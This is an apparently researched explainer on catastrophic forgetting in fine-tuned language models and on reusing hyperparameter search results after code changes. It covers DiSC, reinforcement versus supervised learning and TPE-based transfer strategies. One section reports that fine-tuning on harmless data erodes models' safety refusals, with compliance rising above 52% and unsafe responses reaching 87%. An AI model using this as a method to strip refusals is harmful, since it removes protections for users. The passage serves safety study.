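Post-training had raised Qwen2.5-7B's scores by more than 20 points each on IFEval, MATH and HumanEval, and by less than five on the other tests. For each model, Padmanabhan and colleagues calculated the correlation between the points post-training had added on each of the seven tests and the points fine-tuning then removed. The correlation was 0.83, 0.94 and 0.98 for three of the models and 0.56 for Qwen3-8B (1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship). They conclude that fine-tuning pulls an assistant back towards its base model.

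Some results fit this reading well. Qwen3-8B's base model scored higher than its assistant on BIG-Bench Hard (56.5 against 47.4), and fine-tuning on the news raised the assistant's score to 53.9. Other results don't fit as well. The base model also beat its assistant on MMLU-Pro (47.4 against 34.7), but fine-tuning lowered the assistant's score further, to 26.9. After fine-tuning, the Qwen2.5-7B assistant was worse at mathematics than its base model, and the Llama assistant had lost only a quarter of its post-training gain on IFEval. The correlations, each based on only seven tests, are a better guide to which skills are at risk than to the model's final scores.

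The damage also depends on the documents. Fine-tuning on 3,226 biomedical texts lowered Qwen2.5-7B's IFEval score by 5.5 points but did not lower the Llama assistant's. The models could already answer most of the biomedical questions, so fine-tuning probably had less to change.

Padmanabhan and colleagues tried several standard remedies, and none worked reliably. A penalty for drifting from the original model's outputs helped some models and not others. Training an adapter instead of all the weights reduced Qwen2.5-7B's drop in IFEval score from 14.9 points to 4.8, but the model then answered only 35.6% of the questions about changed facts correctly, compared with 40.9% after ordinary fine-tuning. They also trained each assistant on its own paraphrases of the articles. This lowered Qwen3-8B's IFEval score from 85.5 to 49.9, while training on the original articles lowered it only to 75.5.

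### Distillation via Split Contexts

An assistant can answer questions about an article that is in its prompt without any training. *Distillation via Split Contexts* (DiSC), the method that Padmanabhan and colleagues propose, trains the model to make the same predictions when the article is absent. The teacher and the student start as identical copies of the assistant, but the teacher gets more of the document to work with:

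1. Freeze one copy of the assistant as the teacher. Training changes only the other copy, the student.
2. Choose five sentences from a document at random, always including the last sentence and never the first.
3. Give the teacher each chosen sentence along with everything before it in the document, and record the probabilities it assigns to each token of the sentence.
4. Give the student the sentence alone, and record its probabilities for the same tokens.
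5. Adjust the student's weights to reduce the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two sets of probabilities.

The program needs only one pass through each model per document, because it processes all five sentences together and hides them from one another in the student's input. An earlier method of this kind had to generate new text for every document.

An invented article shows how this differs from ordinary fine-tuning: "Mara Lind moved from Bergen to Lisbon in March. She joined the city's orchestra. Lind gave her first concert in Lisbon in May." The table covers two words of the last sentence. Ordinary fine-tuning always gives the model the earlier sentences, and its loss is the negative log of the probability that the model assigns to the article's word.

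| Word in the article | Probabilities with the earlier sentences | Probabilities without them | Fine-tuning loss | DiSC loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "gave" | gave 0.30, played 0.50, others 0.20 | the same | 1.20 | 0 |
| "Lisbon" | Lisbon 0.70, Bergen 0.05, others 0.25 | Lisbon 0.02, Bergen 0.40, others 0.58 | 0.36 | 2.17 |

Fine-tuning changes the model more to predict "gave", which is only the journalist's choice of word, than to predict "Lisbon", which the model can copy from the first sentence. DiSC trains the student on the new fact but not on the choice of verb. Avoiding needless changes of style may be one reason it does less damage to other skills.

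Fine-tuning also teaches the model about the move from the first sentence, where "Lisbon" is unexpected. DiSC cannot, because the teacher has not seen the fact at that point either. As a result, DiSC teaches the model almost nothing about a fact that appears once and does not affect the rest of the document.

To compare the methods fairly, the researchers trained each model at up to ten learning rates. They kept the version that learned the most facts while losing no more than about five points on each of IFEval, MATH and HumanEval.

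| Changed facts answered correctly (%) | Before training | Fine-tuning | Earlier context distillation | DiSC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 26.4 | 38.5 | 41.5 | 42.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 15.5 | 36.3 | 32.1 | 44.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 20.1 | 33.9 | 35.8 | 44.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 16.3 | 32.6 | 28.3 | 37.4 |

DiSC came first for all four models, and also on the biomedical questions, though for two models it led there by only two or three questions out of 209. It still lowered the Llama assistant's scores by 6 points on IFEval and 5 on HumanEval. More than half of the questions about changed facts were still unanswered or answered wrongly, on a four-option test where guessing would score 25%.

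Ordinary fine-tuning also did far less harm in this comparison. At a lower learning rate, Qwen2.5-7B lost only 4 points on IFEval and still answered 36.3% of the questions correctly. Much of the damage in the first experiment came from choosing the learning rate that taught the most facts.

Replay is another option. *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) reports that mixing in pretraining data greatly reduces forgetting and makes a high learning rate safe.

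### Counting forgetting one answer at a time

The stable averages on reasoning and knowledge tests could still hide negative flips. Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, therefore compared answers one by one. They tested almost 30 pairs of models, each from before and after a stage of training, on 12 sets of multiple-choice questions covering close to 100 subjects. Their two measures are:

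- *Forgetting*: the negative flip rate, as a share of all questions.
- *Backward transfer*: questions answered wrongly before and correctly after, divided by all questions.

Backward transfer here counts only gains, unlike the older measure of the same name, which nets gains against losses.

Lucky guesses can inflate both numbers, so Harmon and colleagues subtract an estimate of their effect. They assume that a model either knows an answer or guesses evenly among the k options. With four options, a guess is wrong three times out of four, so every three wrong answers imply one lucky right one. If accuracy is a, the share of lucky answers is (1 − a)/(k − 1). Multiplying the old version's lucky share by the new version's error rate gives the forgetting expected from chance:

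chance forgetting = (1 − a_before)/(k − 1) × (1 − a_after)

Suppose two versions each answer 80% of four-option questions correctly, but 10% of answers change from right to wrong and another 10% from wrong to right. Chance accounts for 0.2/3 × 0.2, or 1.3%. Subtracting that from the 10% that became wrong gives a corrected forgetting of 8.7%, even though accuracy has not changed.

This correction may be too small. It assumes that the new version misses the questions the old version got right by luck only as often as it misses other questions, but a version that is still guessing would miss three quarters of them. That would raise the chance figure in the example from 1.3% to 5%. Real models probably guess more consistently, since INTELLECT-2, which barely changed during its extra training, had a corrected forgetting rate of only 1.3%.

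| Stage of training | Model | Forgotten (%) | Gained (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Further pretraining on code | Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 7.6 | 6.2 |
| Turning a base model into an assistant | Qwen2.5 7B | 8.2 | 11.0 |
| Turning a base model into an assistant | Llama 3.1 8B | 10.8 | 11.4 |
| Teaching a base model to reason | QwQ 32B | 5.4 | 10.3 |
| Reasoning training for an assistant, small data set | LIMO 32B | 2.6 | 6.2 |
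| Reasoning training for an assistant, large mixed data set | OpenThinker2 32B | 2.9 | 5.3 |
| Reasoning training for an assistant, large code data set | Nemotron Code Reasoning 7B | 17.7 | 6.7 |
| Reasoning training for an assistant, large mathematics data set | OpenMath2 8B | 28.8 | 4.2 |

Harmon and colleagues describe the forgetting in most widely used pipelines as low to moderate, and larger models usually forgot less. The gains were concentrated in mathematics and logic, and the researchers attribute many of them to assistants making better use of knowledge already in the base model. The losses were also uneven, with Llama 3.1 8B forgetting 25% in a small category that covers sports and film recommendations.

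Harmon and colleagues also tested whether merging, which averages the weights from before and after training, recovers lost knowledge. Merging Qwen2.5-Coder 7B with its base model made it worse, and one merged reasoning model, built from OpenThinker3, often repeated words without giving an answer. Only the merge with OpenThinker 7B improved overall results, and only slightly, so merging did not reliably reduce forgetting. Wang similarly found that averaging a small Qwen base model with its code version raised the loss sharply. Harmon and colleagues suggest that their checkpoints had drifted too far apart, and note that successful merges in other studies often combined eight or more models.

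### Why the two studies do not conflict

The studies mostly measured different skills. Harmon and colleagues used only multiple-choice questions and did not test programming, open-ended mathematics or the ability to follow detailed instructions, the three skills that Padmanabhan and colleagues found most fragile. Both studies usually found modest losses in knowledge and reasoning.

In most of the mapping study's pairs, developers added post-training, often with broad data, whereas Padmanabhan and colleagues trained a finished assistant on plain documents, which contain no instructions to follow. Assistants in the mapping study that received large amounts of narrow training also forgot a great deal. Some gave answers inside Python code, or a number when the question called for a letter, so part of their measured forgetting was a failure to follow instructions.

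### Why reinforcement learning may forget less

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model on answers that someone else wrote, while reinforcement learning trains it on its own answers. Researchers call data *on-policy* when the model being trained produced it in its current state.

Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, compared the two approaches on four assistants. The supervised examples were correct answers from a larger Llama model. The reinforcement learning used GRPO, an algorithm that samples a group of answers to each question and favours those that score above the group's average. The researchers trained each model on one task and measured the average change on others, including mathematics and two sets of safety tests. The results for Llama 3.1 8B, in percentage points, were:

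| Trained task | Supervised: trained task | Supervised: other tasks | GRPO: trained task | GRPO: other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | +25.2 | −27.8 | +18.4 | −3.4 |
| MMLU | +11.1 | −38.5 | +14.6 | +0.2 |
| Countdown (arithmetic puzzles) | +25.5 | −36.4 | +60.4 | +0.5 |

Qwen2.5-7B showed the same pattern, but supervised training lowered its scores by less, from 5.6 to 29.2 points. Lower learning rates reduced the forgetting, but the supervised models also learned less.

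Chen and colleagues traced the difference to on-policy data. Removing GRPO's penalty for drifting from the original model changed little in most cases, and models trained with an older algorithm that lacks GRPO's comparison between answers forgot about as little. Models trained with supervised learning also forgot much less when they generated fresh examples before every pass through the data. Generating examples only once, with the original model, was not enough, which may help explain why rewriting the news articles did not protect Padmanabhan and colleagues' models.

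In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) explain why on-policy data might help. They trained a small network to classify handwritten digits as even or odd, and accepted any even digit as the answer for an even image. Suppose the network already tends to answer "4" for a picture of a 4. Reinforcement learning rewards that answer, so it doesn't push the network to change it. A supervised example might give "8" as the answer, which is also acceptable but forces the network to change more than the task requires.

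The Kullback–Leibler divergence between the original and the trained model on the new task explained 96% of the variation in forgetting in the digit experiment and 71% in language models. The change in the weights explained at most 58% in the digit experiment, even when weighted by Fisher information as in elastic weight consolidation. Supervised training on the acceptable answers closest to the network's original behaviour caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning, so the choice of answers mattered more than the algorithm.

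*Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) reaches a related conclusion from a simplified mathematical model. Supervised examples teach their author's style as well as the correct answer, and learning that style can disturb older predictions even when every example is correct.

Other results cast doubt on the divergence as a general predictor. Chen and colleagues found that the relationship did not always hold. Padmanabhan and colleagues found moderate positive correlations with forgetting after training on the news articles, but mostly negative ones after the biomedical texts, with only six data points in each case. In *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting*, Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues (2026) found that reinforcement learning preserved more of the attention heads' original functions in a 3-billion-weight Qwen model, but learned the new task more slowly.

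The advantage of reinforcement learning is clearest in controlled comparisons. Harmon and colleagues saw similar forgetting after supervised and reinforcement learning in published reasoning models, but those models also differed in their data and starting points. Qwen2.5-Math-Instruct, trained with GRPO, forgot 21.4%, mainly because it followed the test prompt poorly and sometimes produced random text in several languages.

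Reinforcement learning needs a way to score answers, and a news article doesn't come with one. Distillation can provide a training signal instead. In *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026), a model wrote programs and trained on feedback from a copy of itself that had extra information. It learned the task while largely keeping its other skills. Supervised training on answers written by that copy worked less well and caused more forgetting.

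### Matching the method to the change

*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026), a study led from UC Berkeley, tests how well different methods cope with different kinds of change. It distinguishes change in *space*, where a model meets a new domain, from change in *time*, where the task stays the same but the world moves on. The main experiments use Qwen3-8B with several kinds of update:

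- *Prompt optimisation* leaves the weights alone and improves the written instructions. GEPA rewrites the prompt after reviewing its results, and ACE keeps an editable playbook.
- *Supervised fine-tuning* trains all the weights on example answers.
- *Self-distillation* (SDFT) does the same while pulling the model towards its previous version's outputs.
- *Reinforcement learning* uses GRPO.
- *Context compression* stores information in a small trained component (Cartridges) or makes temporary weight changes for each input (In-place TTT).

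The study also tests SDPO, which it describes as a form of preference training. *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models* (2026) instead describes SDPO as self-distillation with a teacher that sees feedback such as error messages. Because these descriptions conflict, the study's SDPO scores are difficult to interpret.

| Kind of change | Test | What worked | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
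| New domains | Tool use, then finance, then biology | Self-distillation | Prompt optimisation lost its gains at the next stage |
| Changed facts | Four monthly copies of Wikipedia | GRPO | Self-distillation damaged facts that had not changed |
| Slow trends | Share prices after annual reports, 2015–2020 | Self-distillation, Cartridges | GRPO and prompt optimisation did worse on later years |
| Changes caused by the agent | Chains of tasks in an email program | ACE and supervised fine-tuning | Success still fell as the chains grew longer |

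In the domain test, GEPA raised accuracy on financial questions by almost 40 points, then lost nearly all of that gain during the biology stage. Self-distillation was the only method to finish at or above the untrained model's score in all three domains.

It did badly on changing facts, and its score on unchanged Wikipedia facts halved from about 0.30 to 0.15 on a scale of 0 to 1. GEPA learned more of the changed facts than any other method, but its score on unchanged ones fell from 0.32 to 0.26. GRPO improved less, by 1.6 points on average, but without the same damage. A teacher based on the previous version tends to reinforce beliefs that need to change. DiSC may avoid part of this problem because its teacher is given the new article, but Padmanabhan and colleagues did not test whether the model retained closely related facts.

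Rewards were much less useful for share prices, which annual reports predict only weakly. GRPO can reinforce a poorly grounded forecast that happened to be right. Self-distillation reached about 62% accuracy on future years, compared with about 50% for the untrained model. Results near chance on such noisy data are weak grounds for choosing a method.

The email tests compared only two updates, on models of different sizes. On chains of three dependent tasks, the ACE playbook raised a 32-billion-weight Qwen model's success rate from 32.4% to 46.5%. Fine-tuning on a stronger agent's successful runs raised the 8-billion-weight model's rate from zero to 40%, but that model completed only 6.7% of ten-step chains. The methods could rank differently on larger models or on models that reason before answering, neither of which the study included in its main comparisons.

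### What fine-tuning does to safety training

Models learn to refuse dangerous requests during post-training, so later fine-tuning can erode this behaviour too, even when the new data are harmless. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) tested models that complied with none of a standard set of harmful requests after safety training. Fine-tuning them on 100 ordinary instruction examples raised the compliance rate above 52%, even when the researchers chose the examples whose gradients conflicted least with safety training. Random examples raised it further.

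*Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) found the same weakness in audio models. Fine-tuning on harmless recordings raised the rate of unsafe responses from below 10% to as much as 87%. The researchers specially selected those recordings, so this figure is closer to a worst case than to what a typical developer would see.

*From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) summarises several proposed explanations for why further training can weaken a model's safety behaviour. Safety training may mostly affect the first few tokens of an answer, or depend on a small fraction of the weights. Pretraining also involves far more data, so a model may return towards its earlier behaviour once training resumes, much as Padmanabhan and colleagues suggest for other skills. They did not test safety, so a developer who adds facts with DiSC would still need to test refusals.

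On-policy training may also help here. Chen and colleagues included the two sets of safety tests in the average losses they measured on other tasks, and with GRPO those averages never exceeded 3.4 points for the two larger models. But an average can hide a larger drop in refusals, and a small drop may matter more for safety than for arithmetic.

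## Reusing hyperparameter results after a code change

When developers change the training program, rather than just fine-tuning an assistant on new documents, the hyperparameters they found for the old program may no longer work well. Replacing SGD with Adam, for example, usually changes the best learning rate and adds hyperparameters that SGD doesn't have. The developers then need a new search, and each trial requires training a model and measuring its error.

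Stoll, Franke and colleagues (2020) studied how much an old search can shorten the new one in *Hyperparameter Transfer Across Developer Adjustments*. Developers usually either searched again from scratch or decided by hand which old findings to keep, as the team behind the Go program AlphaGo did. Deciding by hand takes time, and other researchers may be unable to reproduce the result. Stoll and colleagues automated the decision. Their methods need only a list of old trials and the error of each, so they carry over much less than OpenAI's surgery, which kept a network's weights.

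### The formal problem

A *configuration* is one complete choice of values, such as a learning rate of 0.003 with a batch size of 32. A hyperparameter search then has three parts:

- X, the search space.
- f_A(x), the error of algorithm A when it trains with configuration x.
- b, the number of trials the developers can afford.

The task is to find the x in X with the lowest f_A(x) in b trials. A developer adjustment, written Ψ, turns the old algorithm and search space into the new ones:

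(A_new, X_new) = Ψ(A_old, X_old)

The transfer problem is to solve the new search (X_new, f_A_new, b_new) using the results of the old one (X_old, f_A_old, b_old). If the old results help, the developers can reach the same error with a smaller b_new.

Stoll and colleagues divide adjustments by their effect on the search space. A *homogeneous* adjustment leaves it unchanged, as when developers rewrite part of the algorithm or move it to different hardware. The old results still fit the search space but may be misleading, because the best configuration may have changed. A *heterogeneous* adjustment adds or removes a hyperparameter or changes the range of an existing one, so some old results no longer fit the new search space.

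To deal with added and removed hyperparameters, the researchers split both search spaces:

X_new = X_both × X_only-new

X_old = X_both × X_only-old

X_both contains the hyperparameters that exist both before and after the change, and the transfer methods keep only that part of each old configuration. Suppose the old search tuned the learning rate and the dropout rate, and the new code replaces dropout with weight decay. An old trial with a learning rate of 0.003, a dropout rate of 0.2 and an error of 8% becomes a trial with a learning rate of 0.003 and an error of 8%. This loses information, because the 8% depended on both values. Two old trials with the same learning rate and different dropout rates can now seem to contradict each other.

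### The Tree-Structured Parzen Estimator

The methods build on the *Tree-Structured Parzen Estimator* (TPE), which Bergstra, Bardenet and colleagues, in *Algorithms for Hyper-Parameter Optimization*, introduced in 2011. It is a form of *Bayesian optimisation*, which uses a statistical model of the trials so far to choose the next one. According to Watanabe (2023), in *Tree-Structured Parzen Estimator*, the widely used tuning programs Optuna and Hyperopt both offer it. TPE works as follows:

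1. Run some trials with random configurations.
2. Sort the trials by error. Put the best fraction γ into a "better" group and the rest into a "worse" group. Bergstra and colleagues set γ to 0.15.
3. Turn each group into a *density*, a smooth function that is high where the group has many configurations. The density is roughly an average of small bell curves, one centred on each configuration. Statisticians call this a Parzen estimator.
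4. Draw a number of candidates from the better group's density, l(x).
5. Run the candidate with the highest ratio l(x)/g(x), where g(x) is the worse group's density.
6. Add the result to the list and return to step 2.

Here l and g stand for lower and greater error, as in the original paper. Stoll and colleagues instead use g for the better density, so their formula contains the ratio g/l. "Tree-structured" refers to hyperparameters that exist only when another has a certain value. For instance, the dropout rate of a third layer does not exist in a network with two layers.

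Bayes' rule explains why the ratio is a sensible guide. The probability that configuration x belongs in the better group is:

P(better | x) = γ × l(x) / (γ × l(x) + (1 − γ) × g(x))

This probability rises whenever l(x)/g(x) rises, so both put the candidates in the same order. Here are three invented candidates, with γ = 0.15:

| Candidate | l | g | l/g | Probability of belonging in the better group |
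|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 0.20 | 4 | 41% |
| B | 0.30 | 0.05 | 6 | 51% |
| C | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1 | 15% |

TPE runs candidate B because, although more of the good trials were near A, so were many more of the bad ones. Candidate C is in a region where good and bad trials are equally dense, so its probability of being good is the 15% that any configuration starts with.

Stoll and colleagues took their version of TPE from a tuning program published in *BOHB* (Falkner, Klein and Hutter, 2018). This version chooses configurations at random in about a third of trials, so the search never depends entirely on its model. It also requires at least d + 1 configurations for each density, where d is the number of hyperparameters, so two groups that don't overlap need 2(d + 1) trials in total.

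### Four ways to use the old search

The 2020 study compares four simple strategies:

- *Only-optimize-new* sets every shared hyperparameter to its value in the best old configuration and tunes only the new ones. If the best old configuration is no longer permitted, it takes the best one that still is.
- *Drop-unimportant* also tunes the shared hyperparameters that mattered most in the old search. It estimates how much of the variation in error each hyperparameter accounted for, and freezes those below the average.
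- *Best-first* runs the best old configuration as its first trial, with freshly chosen values for any new hyperparameters. After that it uses ordinary TPE.
- *Transfer TPE* (T2PE) lets a model of the old results choose the early trials of the new search.

Only-optimize-new resembles what researchers often do by hand when they add a component to an existing method. Stoll and colleagues give several examples from deep learning, including the papers that introduced the DenseNet image classifier and group normalisation.

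Transfer TPE is the most elaborate of the four. It first fits l and g to the old trials, using only the shared hyperparameters, and then chooses each early configuration in this way:

1. In about a third of trials, draw the entire configuration at random from the new search space.
2. Otherwise, draw the shared hyperparameters from the old model.
3. If the range of a shared hyperparameter has grown, sometimes replace its value with one from the added part.
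4. Draw any new hyperparameters at random, because the old search has no information about them.

After 2(d + 1) new trials, where d is now the number of hyperparameters in the new search space, T2PE stops using the old results and fits a new model to the new ones. This happens after 6 trials for an algorithm with two hyperparameters and after 20 for one with nine. Best-first and T2PE are easy to combine by running the old best configuration first and then using the old model to choose the trials that follow.

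### When a range grows

An old model can never suggest a value outside the old range, so T2PE needs the replacement rule in step 3. The rule gives the added part of a range the same share of trials as it has of the new range:

p = size of the added part / size of the whole new range

As an example of the calculation, one of the study's test cases tunes a *support vector machine*, a classifier that separates classes with a boundary. Its *cost* hyperparameter sets how heavily training penalises examples on the wrong side of the boundary, and its *kernel* determines what shapes the boundary can take. The old search allowed costs from 2⁻⁵ to 2⁵ (about 0.03 to 32), and the new one allows costs from 2⁻¹⁰ to 2¹⁰ (about 0.001 to 1,024).

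Developers usually search such a hyperparameter on a log scale, where the distance from 1 to 2 is the same as from 100 to 200. The rule therefore uses the range's length in exponents. The old range, −5 to 5, is 10 units long, and the new one, −10 to 10, is 20 units long. The added parts, −10 to −5 and 5 to 10, make up 10 of those 20 units, so p = 10/20 = 1/2.

Suppose the old model suggests a cost of 2³ with a polynomial kernel. T2PE keeps the kernel. It also keeps the cost with probability 1/2, and otherwise replaces it with a random value from the added parts of the range, such as 2⁷ or 2⁻⁸. If the range were measured on an ordinary scale instead of a log scale, the added parts would make up about 97% of it, and the rule would discard nearly all the information about cost from the old search.

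The rule applies to each hyperparameter separately, so small extensions to several of them can together alter most suggestions. In another test case, developers add a fifth option to each of six choices. Each choice then switches to the new option with probability 1/5, so T2PE runs the old model's suggestion unaltered with probability 0.8⁶, or about 26%. This helps it explore the new options but weakens the guidance from the old search.

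Shrinking a range is simpler. T2PE ignores every old trial that used a value the new range no longer permits.

### Eight test cases

The study made two adjustments to each of four algorithms. Its convolutional network is an image classifier built from repeated blocks, and the search chooses the operation for each connection within a block. XGBoost combines many decision trees.

| Algorithm | Adjustment | Hyperparameters before and after | Tasks |
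|---|---|---|---|
| Small neural network | 16 times as many units per layer; batch size no longer tuned | 6 → 5 | 4 |
| Small neural network | Choice of activation function for each layer; learning rate now falls during training | 6 → 8 | 4 |
| Convolutional network | One more operation to choose from on every connection | 6 → 6 | 3 |
| Convolutional network | One more node in the block, with three more connections | 3 → 6 | 3 |
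| XGBoost | Four fixed settings become tunable | 5 → 9 | 10 |
| XGBoost | Fixed settings get new values | 6 → 6 | 10 |
| Support vector machine | Different kernel; one hyperparameter removed and one added | 2 → 2 | 10 |
| Support vector machine | Wider range for the cost | 2 → 2 | 10 |

The researchers repeated each measurement with 100 random seeds, so training a model for every trial would have taken far too much compute. Instead, they used lookup tables of finished training runs and models that predict a run's result from earlier data.

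Stoll and colleagues recorded the average result that ordinary TPE reached after 10, 20 and 40 trials, then counted how many trials each strategy needed to match it, up to a limit of 400. A speedup of 2 means that a strategy needed half as many trials as ordinary TPE. The old search also had 10, 20 or 40 trials. The researchers chose these small numbers because a survey of authors at two large machine-learning conferences suggested that most searches have no more than 50 trials.

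The speedups are averaged with the geometric mean, which treats gains and losses evenly. If a strategy is four times faster on one task and four times slower on another, the geometric mean is 1, whereas the ordinary average is about 2.1, which would wrongly suggest an overall speedup.

### Speedups

| Trials in the old search | Target: ordinary TPE after | Best-first | Transfer TPE | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
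| 10 | 10 trials | 1.6 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| 10 | 20 trials | 1.3 | 1.0 | 1.3 |
| 10 | 40 trials | 1.2 | 1.1 | 1.2 |
| 20 | 10 trials | 2.1 | 1.4 | 2.3 |
| 20 | 20 trials | 1.6 | 1.3 | 1.9 |
| 20 | 40 trials | 1.3 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| 40 | 10 trials | 2.6 | 1.7 | 2.9 |
| 40 | 20 trials | 2.1 | 1.5 | 2.3 |
| 40 | 40 trials | 1.6 | 1.3 | 1.7 |

Best-first was 1.2 to 2.6 times as fast as ordinary TPE, and T2PE was 1.0 to 1.7 times as fast. Best-first, the simpler strategy, did better than T2PE in every comparison. Combining the two was up to 2.9 times as fast as ordinary TPE, but adding T2PE to best-first helped only a little, and only when the old search had at least 20 trials.

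A shortage of data may explain why T2PE gained almost nothing from an old search of 10 trials. In five of the eight test cases, the old and new versions share five or six hyperparameters, so filling two separate groups would take 12 or 14 old trials. Best-first needs only one good configuration from the old search.

The speedup shrinks as the target gets harder. Stoll and colleagues report this trend without testing its cause, but the design of the strategies suggests an explanation. The best old configuration is a good starting point and may meet an easy target in the first trial. A hard target requires fine adjustments to the hyperparameters to suit the new code, and the old results are less informative about those adjustments. T2PE also stops using the old results after 2(d + 1) trials and continues as ordinary TPE.

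A smaller speedup can save more trials. After an old search of 40 trials, a speedup of 2.9 reduces 10 trials to about 3.4, while a speedup of 1.7 reduces 40 trials to about 23.5. The combined strategy therefore saves roughly 7 trials on the easiest target, 11 on the middle one and 16 on the hardest. If the old results had provided only a fixed lead of 7 trials, the speedup on the hardest target would have been about 1.2. The early trials evidently improve the rest of the search, even after the old model is no longer used.

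### Why freezing old values often fails

Only-optimize-new and drop-unimportant did so badly that the researchers could not calculate a speedup for them. In the workshop version of the paper, Stoll and colleagues report that these strategies missed the target in 20–70% of cases, even with ten times as many trials as ordinary TPE. The failure rate was 0–6% for TPE, best-first and T2PE.

If a hyperparameter is frozen at a poor value, more trials cannot correct it. According to the search spaces in Stoll and colleagues' appendix, the first adjustment to the small neural network widened its layers from 32 units to 512 and fixed the batch size at 16. A dropout rate that suited 32 units may be too low for 512, because larger networks overfit more easily. The best old learning rate may also have come from a trial with a batch size of 64. Best-first may start with the same poor values, but it uses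 only one trial on them before the search moves on.

Four of the eight adjustments add no hyperparameters. In those cases, only-optimize-new has nothing to tune and can try only one configuration. If that configuration falls short, the method will never meet the target.

Drop-unimportant leaves more hyperparameters free to tune, but it estimates their importance from the old version. A cost hyperparameter that hardly mattered between 0.03 and 32 could matter a great deal at 1,000. The cut-off at the average can also freeze hyperparameters that matter. If three hyperparameters accounted for 60%, 25% and 15% of the variation in error, the average would be 33%, and the strategy would freeze the last two, although together they accounted for 40%.

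Reusing old hyperparameters is a bigger problem when the old search was short. The best of 10 trials is probably not the best configuration even for the old code, and freezing it means an unlucky search affects every later version.

These failures affect research papers as well as products. If researchers add a component to a method and tune only that component's hyperparameters, the others keep values that were tuned without it, so the new component may look worse than it is.

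### Limits of the experiments

All the algorithms in the study are small, and none has more than nine hyperparameters. A team that trains large language models can rarely afford 40 full runs, so its searches would be as short as the shortest ones tested, or shorter. The strategies might still be useful, because the speedups were largest when the target corresponded to few trials. But the old search would probably be short too, and with 10 old trials the best speedup was 1.6.

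The study also counts trials rather than time or money. One of its changes to the neural network doubles the length of training, so each new trial takes about twice as much computation as an old one. The study runs trials one at a time, while many teams run them in parallel. If a team can run 10 trials at once, reducing a search from 10 trials to 3 or 4 saves computation but hardly any time.

Each new search uses results from only one earlier search. Real projects go through many rounds of changes and tuning, and Stoll and colleagues suggest that drawing on several earlier versions could bring further gains.

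None of the strategies checks whether the old results still apply. If a code change turned good configurations into bad ones, T2PE would keep sampling around them until the switch to a new model. Only its random trials, about one in three, would protect against this.

The strategies also don't use useful information about new hyperparameters. When developers make four fixed settings of XGBoost tunable, the algorithm stays the same and the old values are known (the maximum tree depth, for example, was 6). If best-first set all four to their old values, its first trial would repeat the best old run. It has to choose values without this information, because a list of trials doesn't show whether a hyperparameter is new or had a fixed value before. The researchers propose asking the developer or extracting the answer from the source code.

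### Inferring the missing values

Deshwal, Cakmak and colleagues (2024) found a way to estimate such values from the results alone. Their paper, *Sample-Efficient Bayesian Optimization with Transfer Learning for Heterogeneous Search Spaces*, uses a *Gaussian process*, a statistical model that predicts the result of an untried configuration from similar ones and estimates how uncertain the prediction is. The method addresses the same situation as the 2020 paper, which they did not know of when they developed it: developers add hyperparameters, remove them or change their ranges.

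Their *learned imputation* treats each missing value as an unknown constant. Suppose the old XGBoost trials don't record tree depth. If their errors best match those of new trials with a depth of about 6, the model estimates that the old depth was about 6. It can then use the old trials as evidence about that part of the new search space.

Their other method compares two trials only on the hyperparameters that both searches contain:

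similarity = B(i, i′) × sum of k_j(x, x′) over the shared groups of hyperparameters

Here k_j measures how close the two configurations are on group j, and B(i, i′) measures how closely the results of search i track those of search i′. Suppose one search tunes the learning rate, dropout rate and batch size, and another tunes the learning rate, dropout rate and number of layers. The formula compares a trial from each search on the learning rate and dropout rate alone, but compares two trials from the same search on all three hyperparameters. Unlike T2PE, the model uses the old and new trials together throughout the search, and it can learn from the new results how much weight to give the old ones.

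Deshwal and colleagues tested these methods on an artificial function and on two algorithms based on decision trees, with 30 trials from each old search. On the tree-based algorithms, both methods beat Bayesian optimisation from scratch. Learned imputation did best on the artificial function, where the old search had held two of the six inputs at zero. On the larger tree-based problem, comparing shared hyperparameters worked best with few old trials, and learned imputation caught up when there were more.

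*Transfer Learning for Bayesian Optimization on Heterogeneous Search Spaces* (2023) describes a more general method, MPHD, which trains a model on many earlier searches to predict the likely results in a new search space from a description of that space. It improved searches in spaces that were not in its training data. Deshwal and colleagues point out that it needs a lot of earlier data and hand-written descriptions, which a team with one old search may not have.

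### Growing data and growing models

*Obeying the Order* (Hellan, Shen and colleagues, 2023) describes a method similar to best-first for systems whose data keep growing while their code stays the same. It starts each new search with the best configurations from the last five searches, most recent first, and then continues with Bayesian optimisation. The paper compares this with more complicated transfer methods that ignore the order of the searches. In its XGBoost test, the first configuration the simpler method tried made 22.5% fewer errors than the first one tried by the strongest of the others.

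The lead faded after about five trials, and from then on no method was best on every problem. Taking all five configurations from the most recent search worked about as well as taking one from each of five searches. Shuffling the order gave worse results. For gradual changes like these, the latest search seems to hold most of the useful information, which supports Stoll and colleagues' choice to start with a single old search.

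Changing a model's size can sharply change how hyperparameter configurations rank. *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape* (2026) studies direct preference optimisation, a post-training method that teaches a model to favour the better of two answers. The study ranked the same nine configurations on Qwen3 models of different sizes and compared the rankings on a scale where 1 means the same order, 0 no relation and −1 the reverse order. On one overall measure of quality, the small models' rankings agreed closely (0.93). Rankings for small and larger models disagreed (−0.78 to −0.25), and those for the models with 8 and 14 billion weights were unrelated (−0.02).

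A developer who tunes on a small model to save money could therefore begin the real search with one of the worst configurations. Best-first would waste one trial, while freezing the old values could ruin the whole search. The study finds that a short run of the target model can be a better guide than results from a neighbouring size. Falkner and colleagues' program similarly tests many configurations briefly and gives more training only to the best.

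### When a program writes the code changes

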